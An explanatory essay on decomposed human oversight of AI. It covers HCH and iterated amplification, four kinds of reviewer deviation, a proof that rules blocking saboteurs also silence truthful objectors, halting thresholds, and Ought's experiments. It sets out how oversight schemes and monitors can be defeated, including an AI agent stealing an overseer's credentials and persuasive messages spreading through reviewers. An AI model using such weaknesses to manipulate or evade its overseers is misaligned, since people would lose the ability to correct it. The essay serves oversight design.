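# Designing oversight protocols robust to non-compliant human participants

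## How oversight is split among many people, and why they depart from instructions

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when something looks wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate activity aimed at reducing the risks of using a system, and notes that organisations often split the work among several people. An operator watches individual outputs, a domain expert handles borderline cases, developers study the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer monitors communication between operators and developers.

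Decomposed oversight takes this distribution much further. A designer splits one large judgement, such as whether a month of an AI system's programming work is safe to use, into many small subtasks. The designer also writes the instructions and sets the rules for combining the answers into a verdict. Each participant does one or more subtasks, usually without seeing the rest of the job.

Such a scheme depends on participants following the designer's instructions, which they do not always do. Some misunderstand the task or cut corners. A few may want to corrupt the result, and others depart from the instructions because they think the work is harmful. Suppressing every departure protects the verdict from careless and malicious participants, but it also loses the warning of a participant who has noticed a real harm.

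### Reasons for splitting the work

Oversight was originally split among many people because some tasks are too large for one person to oversee. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called such tasks "beyond human scale": one person can neither perform them nor take in enough to judge how well an AI system performs them. Their examples include economic policy and the design of a public transit system. A city could wait ten years to see how a transit design turned out, but that is far too slow for training an AI system. A quicker measure, such as user satisfaction, rewards a system for manipulating users into giving high ratings. Splitting the evaluation among several people can avoid both problems. One person can look up what comparable projects cost while another works out which groups of passengers a design would serve badly.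 Somebody still has to weigh these findings against each other, which requires value judgements.

The same approach helps when the overseer cannot read all the material. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which Wu and colleagues set out to summarise entire books with a version of GPT-3 that could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. A person can check the summary of a short passage against the passage without reading the book.

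Two other reasons to split oversight have become more important as AI systems have improved. The first is that some questions span more fields than any one expert commands. A specialist can often rule out one answer without knowing the right one, so *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses complementary labels, which indicate only that a particular answer is wrong. Enough of these labels yield an unbiased estimate of how well the AI system performs. The second reason is the volume of AI output. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the quantity of output may overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does.

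Splitting oversight assumes that the pieces are easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that current proposals expect a single person to judge each subtask clearly and correctly. They doubt that this will hold for AI safety research, where one subtask might be to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Experts disagree about such questions. Splitting still helps if each piece is easier than the original question, but it is unclear how far this is true of safety research. Where a subtask has no agreed answer, a departure from instructions can also look the same as an honest difference of opinion.

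### HCH and iterated amplification

The purest version of the idea is a thought experiment called HCH, from Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). A man named Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on, forming a tree of people. Each person answers the question he receives if he can, and otherwise asks the people below him smaller questions, which they handle the same way. To prove a mathematical conjecture, the person at the top might ask for three lemmas, and the people below him might ask for simpler lemmas, until the requests reach someone who can write out a proof. The questions have to shrink, because if everyone passes the question on unchanged, nobody works on it. When a reader asked what ten levels could achieve with one day and ten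 subquestions per person, Christiano guessed at something like going from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. That tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, so if real people departed from instructions once per million days, there would still be more than a thousand departures.

Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate such a tree without assembling the people. A human takes a question, puts subquestions to several copies of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer. The model then trains on the question and the final answer, so it learns to produce in one step what the human and the copies produced together. At first the model answers at random, so the human does all the work. Once its answers to simple questions become usable, the human can combine them to answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns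 to answer in turn. If all goes well, the finished model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of that human. Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network, and the model learned almost as efficiently as one trained on the correct answers. However, they used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real problems this way.

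Christiano and colleagues also compared the copies with a human organisation and counted it an advantage that nobody has to manage the copies' "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences". This advantage holds for the copies but not for the people whose decisions the model learns to imitate. If those people often depart from their instructions, the model may learn to do so too. A scheme that uses people throughout doesn't have this advantage at all.

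### Three pictures of the human component

HCH does not specify what kind of person fills each place in the tree, and the argument for trusting the tree depends on this. William Saunders, an AI alignment researcher, distinguished three possibilities.

In the hired-worker picture, a worker named Bob takes jobs on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. He sees one question, thinks about it briefly, sends subquestions to other workers and returns an answer. The case for safety rests largely on Bob meaning well and reasoning with ordinary human concepts. He also has to write to the other workers in plain language, which an outsider can monitor.

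In the lookup-table picture, a safety team led by Alice writes down 100 million possible questions and, for each one, the subquestions to ask and some simple code for combining the replies. There is no worker, so trusting the system means trusting the team's expertise, proofs and demonstrations.

In the manual picture, Bob again works under tighter direction. Alice's team studies how people like Bob split questions, writes a manual that tells him how to do it safely, and then monitors his work. Bob now serves as a compressed version of the table, and he is needed only because the full table would be too long to write.

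A worker's departure from instructions means something different in each case. The hired worker has few instructions, and the argument for safety depends on his good sense. If he sees that a literal answer would mislead somebody and does something else, the system is working as its defenders hoped. The danger is a worker who means harm, or one whom somebody has talked into it. Under the manual, safety depends on predictable compliance. The team has worked out what the system will do when Bob follows the rules, so if he improvises, even for good reasons, the system does something the team never examined. The lookup table can only apply its rules, so it can neither depart from them nor detect that one is wrong.

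Saunders thought the hired-worker picture was incomplete, because a large tree of well-meaning people might still hand control to some unsafe process, on purpose or by accident. He looked to the design work in the other two pictures to prevent this. One drawback raised in discussion of his proposal was that a manual seems to require its writers to foresee problems, whereas part of the appeal of building a system from human reasoning had been that it might cope with problems nobody foresaw. The defence was that someone following a manual keeps some judgement. Bob can recognise a typing error in a question and answer the question the sender meant, but a table would fail. He can do less of this under low-bandwidth oversight, which restricts each participant to very small amounts of information.

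The typing error is a trivial case, but it shows a participant serving a task's purpose by departing from its literal instructions. Anyone designing a protocol with human participants has to decide how much of this to allow.

### Four kinds of deviation

A deviation is any departure by a participant from the assigned task, whatever the motive. Suppose an AI agent has rewritten a hospital's records software. The designer cuts the new code into several hundred fragments and shows each participant one fragment at a time with a one-line description. The designer tells participants to answer yes if the code does what the description states and no otherwise.

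- **Error.** The participant tries to do the task and gets it wrong. She misreads a date and answers yes to a fragment that deletes records a year earlier than its description states.
- **Shirking.** The participant withholds effort. He answers yes to thirty fragments in a row without reading them, because most fragments are fine and the pay is the same.
- **Sabotage.** The participant means to corrupt the result. He sees that a fragment described as a local backup also sends patients' files to an outside address, and he answers yes because he wants the files to leak.
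- **Conscientious deviation.** The participant believes that doing the task as assigned would cause or hide harm. Her fragment deletes the log of who has opened patients' files, exactly as the description states, so the instructions call for a yes. She thinks the deletion would cover up snooping by staff, and she answers no.

These definitions depend on participants' motives, but the designer sees only their answers. The conscientious participant's "no" is wrong according to the instructions, just as it would be from someone who misread the code. The saboteur's "yes" is identical to the one a shirker would have given to that fragment. The conscientious participant may also be mistaken about the facts, since a fragment she never saw might copy the log to a secure archive first. She gives the designer more information if she makes an objection, which is an explicit report that the task or the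 job should not go ahead as assigned.

Working conditions explain a good deal of error. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 people in the United States who label data and rate outputs for AI companies. Of these, 87% regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Among those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. Careful checking can also cost workers money. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor said that her client slashed the time allowed for each task, and that she and her colleagues then weren't paid for tasks that ran over.

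Some habits fall between error and shirking because they save people effort, but nobody has decided to neglect the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes experienced programmers who treat an AI agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and who assume that code is correct once it passes its tests.

Conscientious motives for deviating are also common. In the survey by Communications Workers of America, 74% of the workers worried about AI's role in spreading disinformation and 54% about surveillance. About half, 52%, believed they were training AI to replace other people in their jobs, which could lead some to object and others to spoil the data. These figures don't show how many workers ever changed an answer because of such concerns, and the number may be small.

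### Where people do this work in 2026

Complete schemes for decomposed oversight are still at the research stage. They belong to a wider family of proposed protocols for scalable oversight, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using any of these protocols in production. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review that covers several of them, says it is too early to rank them for AI agents in real use.

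Recent experiments tend to give people only part of the split work. The model handles the subtasks it is confident about and passes the others to a person, an approach that *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes as a selective alternative to iterated amplification. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested a version on 3,957 safety-related questions, using 416 paid raters and taking the most common of three answers. A Gemini model split each question, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the remaining subtasks to the rater. Accuracy rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with it. But on the questions that the AI alone got wrong, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The comparison is observational, so the method may not account for the whole drop. On one set of questions, the model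 had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, which left the raters little to do except approve. A rater who accepts a wrong suggestion weakens oversight, even if it is an honest mistake.

Approval is also the small oversight task that programmers know best. For a long time, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had to approve each command or file change by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove neglect. Anthropic has since made an automatic check the default on several plans, and reports that the check did at least as well as manual review on every measure tested.

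The largest body of human work of this kind is paid rating and labelling. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI laboratories, has more than 100,000 people in its network, and that its competitor Surge AI has hundreds of thousands of gig workers. The workers' tasks can be very narrow. In circe's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a mathematics student finds and corrects the first faulty line in a model's reasoning, and other mathematicians on the platform must approve every problem he sets. This arrangement is simpler than HCH because the workers do not split questions for one another and their answers mostly become training data or grades for a model.

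As in the schemes that researchers propose, though, participants often work without the context. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) follows a Mercor contractor under the pseudonym Katya. She wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, along with model answers and detailed grading criteria, and other workers then reviewed the results. Her managers referred only to "the client", and nobody told her whose AI she was training or what the project was for. She liked the work, but if it had been harmful, she would have had little way of finding out.

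## Deciding which deviations to suppress and which to let through

Ideally, an oversight scheme would resist corruption by a few saboteurs while still allowing a few truthful objectors to correct it. A scheme that relies only on participants' reports can't do both, because a saboteur and an objector can send exactly the same report.

### The dilemma and its proof

Suppose *n* participants each report that a job is safe or that it is harmful, and an aggregation rule turns their reports into one result. A designer who fears up to *t* saboteurs might ask for this guarantee: whenever the other *n* − *t* participants all agree, the result is what they report, whatever the *t* saboteurs say. (This is possible only if *t* is less than half of *n*. Otherwise two groups with opposite reports could both count as "the others".)

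The same guarantee makes *t* truthful objectors powerless. The proof compares two jobs.

1. One job is harmless. Honestly, *n* − *t* participants report "safe", while *t* saboteurs report "harmful" in order to block it. By the guarantee, the result is "safe".
2. Another job is harmful. This time *n* − *t* participants miss the harm and report "safe", while the same *t* people notice it and truthfully report "harmful".
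3. The rule receives identical reports for both jobs, so it returns the same result for both. The harmful job passes.

Conversely, any rule that lets those *t* people stop the harmful job when they are telling the truth also lets them stop the harmless one when they are lying.

With five reviewers, the simplest rules differ only in how many objections it takes to stop a job.

| Objections needed to stop a job | Saboteurs who cannot block a harmless job | Truthful objectors who cannot stop a harmful job | Saboteurs who cannot get a harmful job approved if everyone else objects |
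|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 (majority) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Requiring one more objection to stop a job protects harmless work from one more saboteur, but it also allows one more truthful objection to be overridden. Saboteurs who want a harmful job to pass are easier to stop when fewer objections are required. If one objection is enough, a single truthful reviewer can stop the job even when four saboteurs approve it.

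The proof also covers more elaborate rules, such as those that give some participants more weight than others or involve chance. The same people object in both cases, so their objections carry the same weight, and a rule that involves chance gives both jobs the same chance of passing. To tell the cases apart, the designer has to know something beyond the reports, such as which participants could be saboteurs or what the job does.

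### The case for suppressing every deviation

The computer science literature on unreliable participants leans towards suppression. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) designed a backup service in which members of a group, such as 500 students, store copies of each other's files. They sorted the computers into three classes. Altruistic computers follow the protocol exactly, even against their own interest. Rational ones deviate only when this serves a known interest, such as saving storage. The rest are Byzantine, the standard term for components that may do anything. This class includes computers that pursue a goal the designer doesn't know about, so a conscientious deviator would be classed with broken and hostile machines. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) similarly treats players with unknown preferences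 as analogues of faulty players or adversaries.

These cases are grouped together because nobody can observe motives or list every tactic in advance. Aiyer and colleagues argue that a designer should prove a protocol works whatever the deviators do, rather than only test it against the attacks the designer thought of. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, takes the same view of games. Players may act unexpectedly because their computers are faulty, they misunderstand the game or they want something unusual. Halpern favours strategies that protect the other players whatever the reason, and calls a set of strategies *t*-immune if nobody who follows it ends up worse off when up to *t* others depart from it. This property concerns the compliant players' payoffs and the proof's guarantee concerns the verdict, but neither depends on why people deviate.

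Saboteurs can also pose as objectors. During the Second World War, the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), an American intelligence agency, wrote the *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* to teach ordinary people how to hamper an enemy. According to the CIA's *The Art of Simple Sabotage* (2019), the OSS director had parts of it spread in enemy states. The manual advises people in meetings to urge caution, to refer matters to committees of at least five, and to "be worried about the propriety of any decision". In written records, someone who follows this advice looks like a careful reviewer.

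The remaining argument for suppressing deviations is predictability, which was also the appeal of the manual Alice's team wrote for Bob. Every exception that participants can make at their own discretion adds behaviour the designer has not examined.

The sabotage manual itself weakens the argument about disguise, because it also tells managers to "apply all regulations to the last letter" and to approve defective parts whose flaws are not visible. A saboteur can therefore do damage while appearing to comply. Ignoring lone objections does not prevent this, and it discards the warning of someone who might have reported the defective part. Predictability also has a drawback, since a scheme that always follows its instructions will repeat any mistake in them. Being unable to observe motives matters less than it seems, because the designer mainly needs to know whether the job is harmful, and somebody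 can often check that without knowing why a participant objected.

### The case for letting some deviations through

Instructions can be wrong, and someone who breaks into the designer's account can make them malicious. In the hospital example, nobody who follows the instructions will report the deletion of the access log, however many people review the deletion. Even when the instructions are sound, one participant may be the only person to notice a harm, because nobody else saw the relevant fragment or knows the field.

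People with unusual motives can also keep a system working. Halpern describes Gnutella, a file-sharing network in which a purely selfish user had no reason to share anything. Almost 70% of users shared no files, and the top 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. A designer who excluded everyone with unexplained preferences would have lost those hosts.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, an overseer is effective if she can make a difference to what happens, knows enough about the situation, controls her own actions and has "fitting intentions", meaning that she intends to reduce risks while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. The definition does not require obedience, so a participant who refuses a task because he believes it is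 harmful can satisfy it. Sterz and colleagues also say that an overseer needs more than "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that disregards people's actions by default. A lone objection under majority rule comes close to a pseudo-option, because it has no effect unless two others object as well.

In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) argue that purely procedural oversight is contradictory, because organisations bring people in to exercise discretion and then define the job as a fixed routine, much like the algorithm under review. The paper draws on the historian Lorraine Daston's distinction between rules executed mechanically and rules that serve as models, which people apply with judgement and attention to exceptions. Its pilot studies tried out exercises in moral reflection, so they don't show that discretion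 catches more harm.

*Don't blame me* (2026) provides some indirect evidence of how powerlessness affects overseers. In its experiment, people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. People who feel this way may stop looking for problems, but the finding concerns their sense of responsibility, not how many problems they caught.

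A supporter of suppression can reply that a participant who sees only one fragment usually has less context than the designer, and might object to a deletion that another fragment makes harmless. They can add that a designer who wants participants' judgement can ask for it in the instructions. This is good advice, because a participant who is allowed to object openly does not have to falsify an answer to be heard. However, the designer still has to decide what effect a lone objection has, and the proof applies to objections whether or not they were invited.

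### A threat model of human oversight

Security specialists have begun to study how an attacker might turn overseers into a weakness. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), most of them at the German Federal Office for Information Security, model oversight as if it were software and map the data that flows through it. Users exchange inputs and outputs with the AI system and can report problems to the oversight staff. The AI system sends the staff data about its operation, which a separate IT system helps them interpret. The staff can intervene, for instance by shutting the AI system down. They send reports to a "superior", such as the organisation's management, and receive instructions in return. An external advisory board sends them guidelines.

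Ditz and colleagues then look for attacks on each part. They list the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues among the assets to protect. Coercion undermines an overseer's self-control, because someone else then controls what she does, and bribery undermines her fitting intentions. A hostile person might get a job as an overseer, or an AI agent might steal an overseer's credentials and act in her name. The countermeasures include training against manipulation, rules on conflicts of interest, and red teaming, in which an independent group simulates attacks. Training against coercion also covers how to escalate a threat and how to reach a secure whistleblowing channel.

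In this threat model, refusing the AI system's output is an ordinary intervention. The EU AI Act, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, also requires that overseers be able to override, reverse or disregard what a system produces. But a participant who thinks the designer's instructions are harmful needs some power to refuse the designer, and the model provides little. Reports go to the same superior who issued the instructions. The advisory board sends guidelines and receives nothing back. The whistleblowing channel comes closest, but it is meant for people under threat or undue pressure, and it doesn't determine what happens to the job in the meantime. Ditz and colleagues do consider attackers who impersonate an authority, so an overseer could be right to refuse a forged instruction, but their list of threats doesn't include a harmful instruction from the real superior.

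How the model would classify a well-founded refusal depends on what "fitting intentions" means. Sterz and colleagues use the phrase to mean an intention to reduce risk, while Ditz and colleagues restate it as agreement between the staff's goals and those of the oversight application. If the application's goal really is to reduce risk, the two definitions agree and the refusal is legitimate. If its goal is in practice whatever management instructs, the same refusal looks like an insider threat. It would help to add a flow of reports from overseers to someone outside the chain of command, and to list the loss of a truthful objection as a threat.

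### Three ways out

The proof assumed that the designer wants absolute protection against saboteurs, whether they are trying to stop a job or get one approved, and that reports are the rule's only input. A designer can drop any of these assumptions.

One option is to let an objection halt a job but not alter its result. A saboteur can then delay harmless work, but she can't get a harmful job approved or write her own changes into the output. This works when delay does little harm. If the job is an urgent security fix for the hospital's software, a saboteur can keep patients' files exposed just by halting it.

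Another option is to bring in information from outside the reports. Somebody can run the code, inspect the whole job or ask the objector for reasons that a third person can verify. The two jobs in the proof produce identical reports, but only one is harmful, so a good enough test will tell them apart. How much this helps depends on the test, since a saboteur can also give plausible reasons.

The designer can also accept that some saboteurs will succeed and some truthful objectors will fail, and set the threshold for halting a job by comparing the harm each error would do. The three options work well together. An objection halts the job, a check follows, and the comparison of harms determines how much evidence it takes to trigger the check.

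### The running example and the cost threshold

In an invented example, an organisation's AI agents complete 10,000 jobs a week, of which 20 are harmful. Five reviewers look at each job, and each has a 15% chance of objecting if the job is harmful and a 2% chance if it is harmless. The 15% is low because each reviewer sees only part of the job, and the harm may be visible only in the whole.

In an average week the reviewers complete 50,000 reviews. Of these, 100 concern harmful jobs and produce 15 objections. The other 49,900 concern harmless jobs and produce 998 false objections. So only about 1.5% of objections are correct, even though a reviewer is far more likely to object to a harmful job than to a harmless one. A harmful job receives 0.75 objections on average, so a truthful objector will often be the only one.

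Whether an objection justifies a halt depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the job is harmful, given everything the designer knows. Let *h* be the cost of letting a harmful job through, and *c* the cost of halting a harmless one. Assume for now that halting a harmful job always exposes the harm and costs nothing extra. The expected costs are then:

- halting the job: (1 − *p*) × *c*
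- letting it through: *p* × *h*

Halting is cheaper when *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which rearranges to

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*).

If halting a harmless job is as bad as letting a harmful one through, the designer should halt a job only when it is more likely than not to be harmful. If letting a harmful job through is 99 times as bad as halting a harmless one, the designer should halt any job with more than a 1% probability of being harmful.

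In the running example, the odds that a job is harmful start at 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. An objection is 7.5 times as likely for a harmful job as for a harmless one (15% divided by 2%). One reviewer's objection therefore raises the odds to 7.5 to 499, or about 1 to 66.5, before the designer looks at the other four answers. At those odds, halting is worthwhile if a missed harm costs more than 66.5 times as much as a needless halt. If a halt means a $100 check, the harm has to exceed $6,650. If it means abandoning work worth $10,000, the harm has to exceed $665,000. A designer who makes halts cheaper can therefore act on weaker evidence.

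The formula depends on accurate estimates. A check that recognises only a fraction *q* of harmful jobs reduces the expected harm from such a job by only *q* × *h*, so the threshold rises to *c* / (*c* + *q* × *h*). The cost *c* may also grow with the number of halts, because a few people do all the checking and other jobs wait while they work. If the designer treats the possible harm as practically unlimited, the threshold falls almost to zero and every objection justifies a halt, which is what a saboteur would want.

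### What a power to halt gives a saboteur

Halpern illustrates the danger with a group at a bargaining table. If everyone stays, each person gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. A job that any reviewer can halt is also vulnerable to a single person. Suppose that 100 reviewers each review 500 jobs a week in the running example, and that one objection halts a job. A saboteur who objects to everything halts 500 jobs a week, or 5% of the total. She could also object only to security fixes, which would stop fewer jobs and be harder to notice.

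Saboteurs also make honest objections less informative. If 5% of reviewers object to every job they see, a randomly chosen reviewer objects to a harmful job with probability 19.25% and to a harmless one with probability 6.9%. An objection is then 2.8 times as likely for a harmful job as for a harmless one, down from 7.5 times. A missed harm would have to be about 179 times as bad as a needless halt before one objection justifies stopping the job.

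Shirkers can have the same effect if objecting takes less effort than reading the job. Aiyer and colleagues faced a similar problem in their backup service. A computer could send a permitted "timeout" message instead of one that used more resources, and the others would have struggled to prove that it was cheating. Part of their solution was to balance the resources the two messages used, so that nobody gained by sending the wrong one.

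Cryptographers have studied the malicious version of the problem in secure multi-party computation, where several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their private data. Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas (2015), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort*, note that protocols built to withstand a dishonest majority let a single malicious party stop the computation. They study protocols in which any stop forced this way exposes at least one malicious party.

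Designers can record who halted each job, but a halt doesn't prove sabotage, because honest reviewers halt harmless jobs too. In the running example, an honest reviewer with 500 jobs makes about ten false objections a week. A saboteur who objects to all 500 stands out immediately, while one who makes fifteen false objections could pass for an honest reviewer having a bad week. Punishing every false objection would restrain both saboteurs, but it would also discourage honest reviewers from objecting. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who have to file a report after overriding a system may leave its output alone if they doubt they could explain the override well.

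## Splitting the work without hiding its purpose

In the running example, a reviewer who looks at a harmful job objects only 15% of the time, because she sees only part of it. The designer can partly control that rate by choosing where to split the job and what to tell each participant. Telling participants little makes them harder to manipulate and protects confidential information, but it also withholds the facts that would let them recognise a harm.

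### Self-contained subtasks

Designers usually look for self-contained subtasks, which someone can solve without knowing about the wider job. For example, a person could solve a self-contained piece of a physics problem without having seen the whole problem, or even knowing that it is about physics. Such subtasks are convenient because anyone can start on one immediately.

Self-contained subtasks leave out background, including the job's purpose. In the hospital example, a participant can't tell from the screen whether deleting the access log removes duplicates or covers up snooping.

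Some harms are still visible when a task is split into fragments. A fragment that sends patients' files to an outside address looks suspicious by itself. Other harms are visible only when fragments are seen together. Suppose one fragment compiles a list of patients with a certain diagnosis, and another emails a list to a partner company. Both are routine, and only somebody who sees both can tell that the hospital is about to disclose diagnoses. If each participant sees only one fragment, adding more participants won't help, because none of them will see both.

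### Low-bandwidth oversight

Some proposals deliberately limit what each participant sees, to protect them from manipulation. In Christiano's *Universality and security amplification*, an "attack" is a sequence of messages that makes a person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Extra reviewers offer little protection, because an argument that persuades one may persuade them all. Persuasive messages can also spread through a tree of well-meaning people, since each person passes on whatever seems urgent, true or not.

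Low-bandwidth oversight limits each participant to a set of possible inputs small enough for the designer to search for attacks. Christiano felt fairly safe with 10⁸ possible inputs and unsafe with 10³⁰. Two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 are enough to give 10⁸ combinations. He estimated that one person, spending 30 seconds on each input, could generate about 200,000 a year, and ten people two million. Actively looking for attacks might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as drawing inputs at random, so a search equivalent to 100 million random inputs seemed feasible.

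Christiano also worked out when splitting a question makes it safer. He measured the complexity of a question *Q* as −log *µ*(*Q*), where *µ*(*Q*) is the probability that a well-meaning person picking questions at random would choose *Q*. The hope is that simple questions, which come up often, contain no attacks.

1. Suppose that half the time, the person picks a random wider question and then a random one of its *N* subquestions.
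2. A given subquestion then comes up with a probability of at least *S* / 2*N*, where *S* is the combined probability of all the wider questions that contain it.
3. The subquestion is therefore simpler than *Q*, the question it actually came from, as long as *Q* makes up less than 1/(2*N*) of *S*.

With 16 subquestions, someone who sees only one of them should have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the question behind it. A subquestion about when some event happened could easily meet this condition, because it might come from an inquiry into the Great Depression, the Spanish flu or many other things.

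Christiano expected to find a better definition of complexity, and a subquestion can be simpler than its parent for other reasons. But in this argument, participants are protected because they can't tell what their work is for. A participant who can't guess the purpose can't object to it, only to a subtask that looks wrong in itself.

Narrow views also make the group less capable. Translations get worse if no translator may look at a whole sentence, and Christiano accepted this loss. More worryingly, a group can do harm through a series of innocent steps. One participant describes the user's values, and another works out which behaviour would best serve the values described. Both act sensibly, but the resulting system pursues the description even where it is wrong. Christiano concluded that being sensible isn't enough to prevent this, and people need to understand which steps are dangerous.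 When nobody sees how the steps fit together, the designer has to build that understanding into the rules in advance.

### Ought's two experiments

Ought, a research organisation, tested how well people solve problems in pieces. From September to November 2018 it ran a relay with 103 volunteer programmers. Each had ten minutes to work on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. The next volunteer, who had seen none of the earlier work, then took over the notes and code. The volunteers worked for 48 hours in total, began 40 problems and solved four. More than five people worked on 25 of the 40. One volunteer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

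In the longest chain, 41 players spent a total of almost seven hours on one problem. They made substantial progress but didn't solve it, probably in part because one line of code handled the first digit of a number incorrectly. Nobody had hidden the bug, but it remained through the last turn because ten minutes was too short to understand both the problem and the code well enough to find it. One participant recalled ten-page documents that took his whole turn to read. He made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do without understanding the full problem. Such self-contained steps helped players contribute but gave them no reason to examine the rest of the code. The relay wasn't rigorously compared with solo work, and its players were inexperienced, so the low success rate may partly reflect lack of practice.

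In the second experiment, which Ought reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), participants judged claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built a "claim tree" to support it, and a second expert added quotes to rebut the argument. In a tree of depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with supporting and rebutting quotes. At depth 2, quotes supported several subclaims, which supported the main claim, and each judge saw one step without the others. The judges never read the review. They estimated how likely each step was to be valid, and the method accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

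The main analysis covered 49 trees and 2,722 judgments, with at least four judges per step. Ought combined the judges' estimates by taking a chosen percentile and checking whether it exceeded a threshold. The table gives the settings that produced the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true. Recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, so it does not measure harms caught.

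| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0 of 26 | 23 of 25 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 2 of 26 | 16 of 25 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 1 of 25 | 14 of 24 |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, and those for depth 2 to 49.)

If false claims stand for harmful jobs and true claims for harmless ones, the depth-2 setting stopped 24 of 25 harmful jobs but also 14 of 24 harmless ones. It did so by using the first percentile of the judges' answers at each step, which is close to the most sceptical answer. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the first percentile is 10.3%. A depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments on average, and one very low estimate could be enough to reject the claim.

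The results depended heavily on this choice. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, depth-2 precision fell to 0.60 and recall was 0.50. With the median and a threshold of 75%, precision was 0.60 and recall was 0.25. The judges disagreed widely and tended to believe what they read. Their average estimates were usually above 50% even for false claims. Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, so a new set of claims would probably produce worse results. The experiment did not establish a difference between depths 1 and 2.

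Missing context explains many of the errors. In a closer analysis using the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold, the method accepted nine false claims. In eight of them, the judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. The rest of the review made it fairly clear that they were immature adults, one a college graduate, but the evidence was too scattered to fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

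In another case, the subclaims seemed to support the main claim but skipped a step in the logic. The expert who wrote the rebuttals couldn't point this out, because a rebuttal could contain only quotes from the review. Even a person with full context may be unable to correct the group if the designer gives her no suitable way to express the problem.

Neither experiment tested moral objection, because the puzzles and film reviews were harmless and gave nobody a reason to refuse. People may be more alert to cruelty than to a misread review, which would make harms easier to catch than these errors. But every answer in a harmful job can be correct, in which case there is no error to find.

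### Piecework for an undisclosed purpose

Katya, a Mercor contractor, never learned whose AI she was training. Many other data workers also do small tasks without knowing their purpose.

An early case is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google developed AI to help analysts sort drone video and choose targets. According to The Intercept (2019), Google sent satellite images in October 2017 to CrowdFlower, a crowd-work company later renamed Figure Eight. Its workers labelled objects in the images so that Google's software could learn to tell buildings from trees. An account executive at Figure Eight confirmed that the workers didn't know they were working for Google or the military, and described this as normal. A former worker said people were usually given a reason for a task, such as helping machines recognise a product, but not told which company would get the data.

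When Google's own employees found out about Maven, several resigned, others openly challenged the company's leadership, and Google announced that it would not renew the work. At Figure Eight, the account executive knew of no discontent among the workers, even after the press had revealed the project. Some of those workers may never have learned that they had taken part, but knowledge may not be the only reason for the difference. Google's employees also had colleagues to organise with, while Figure Eight's workers were scattered across several countries and did individual tasks on an opaque platform.

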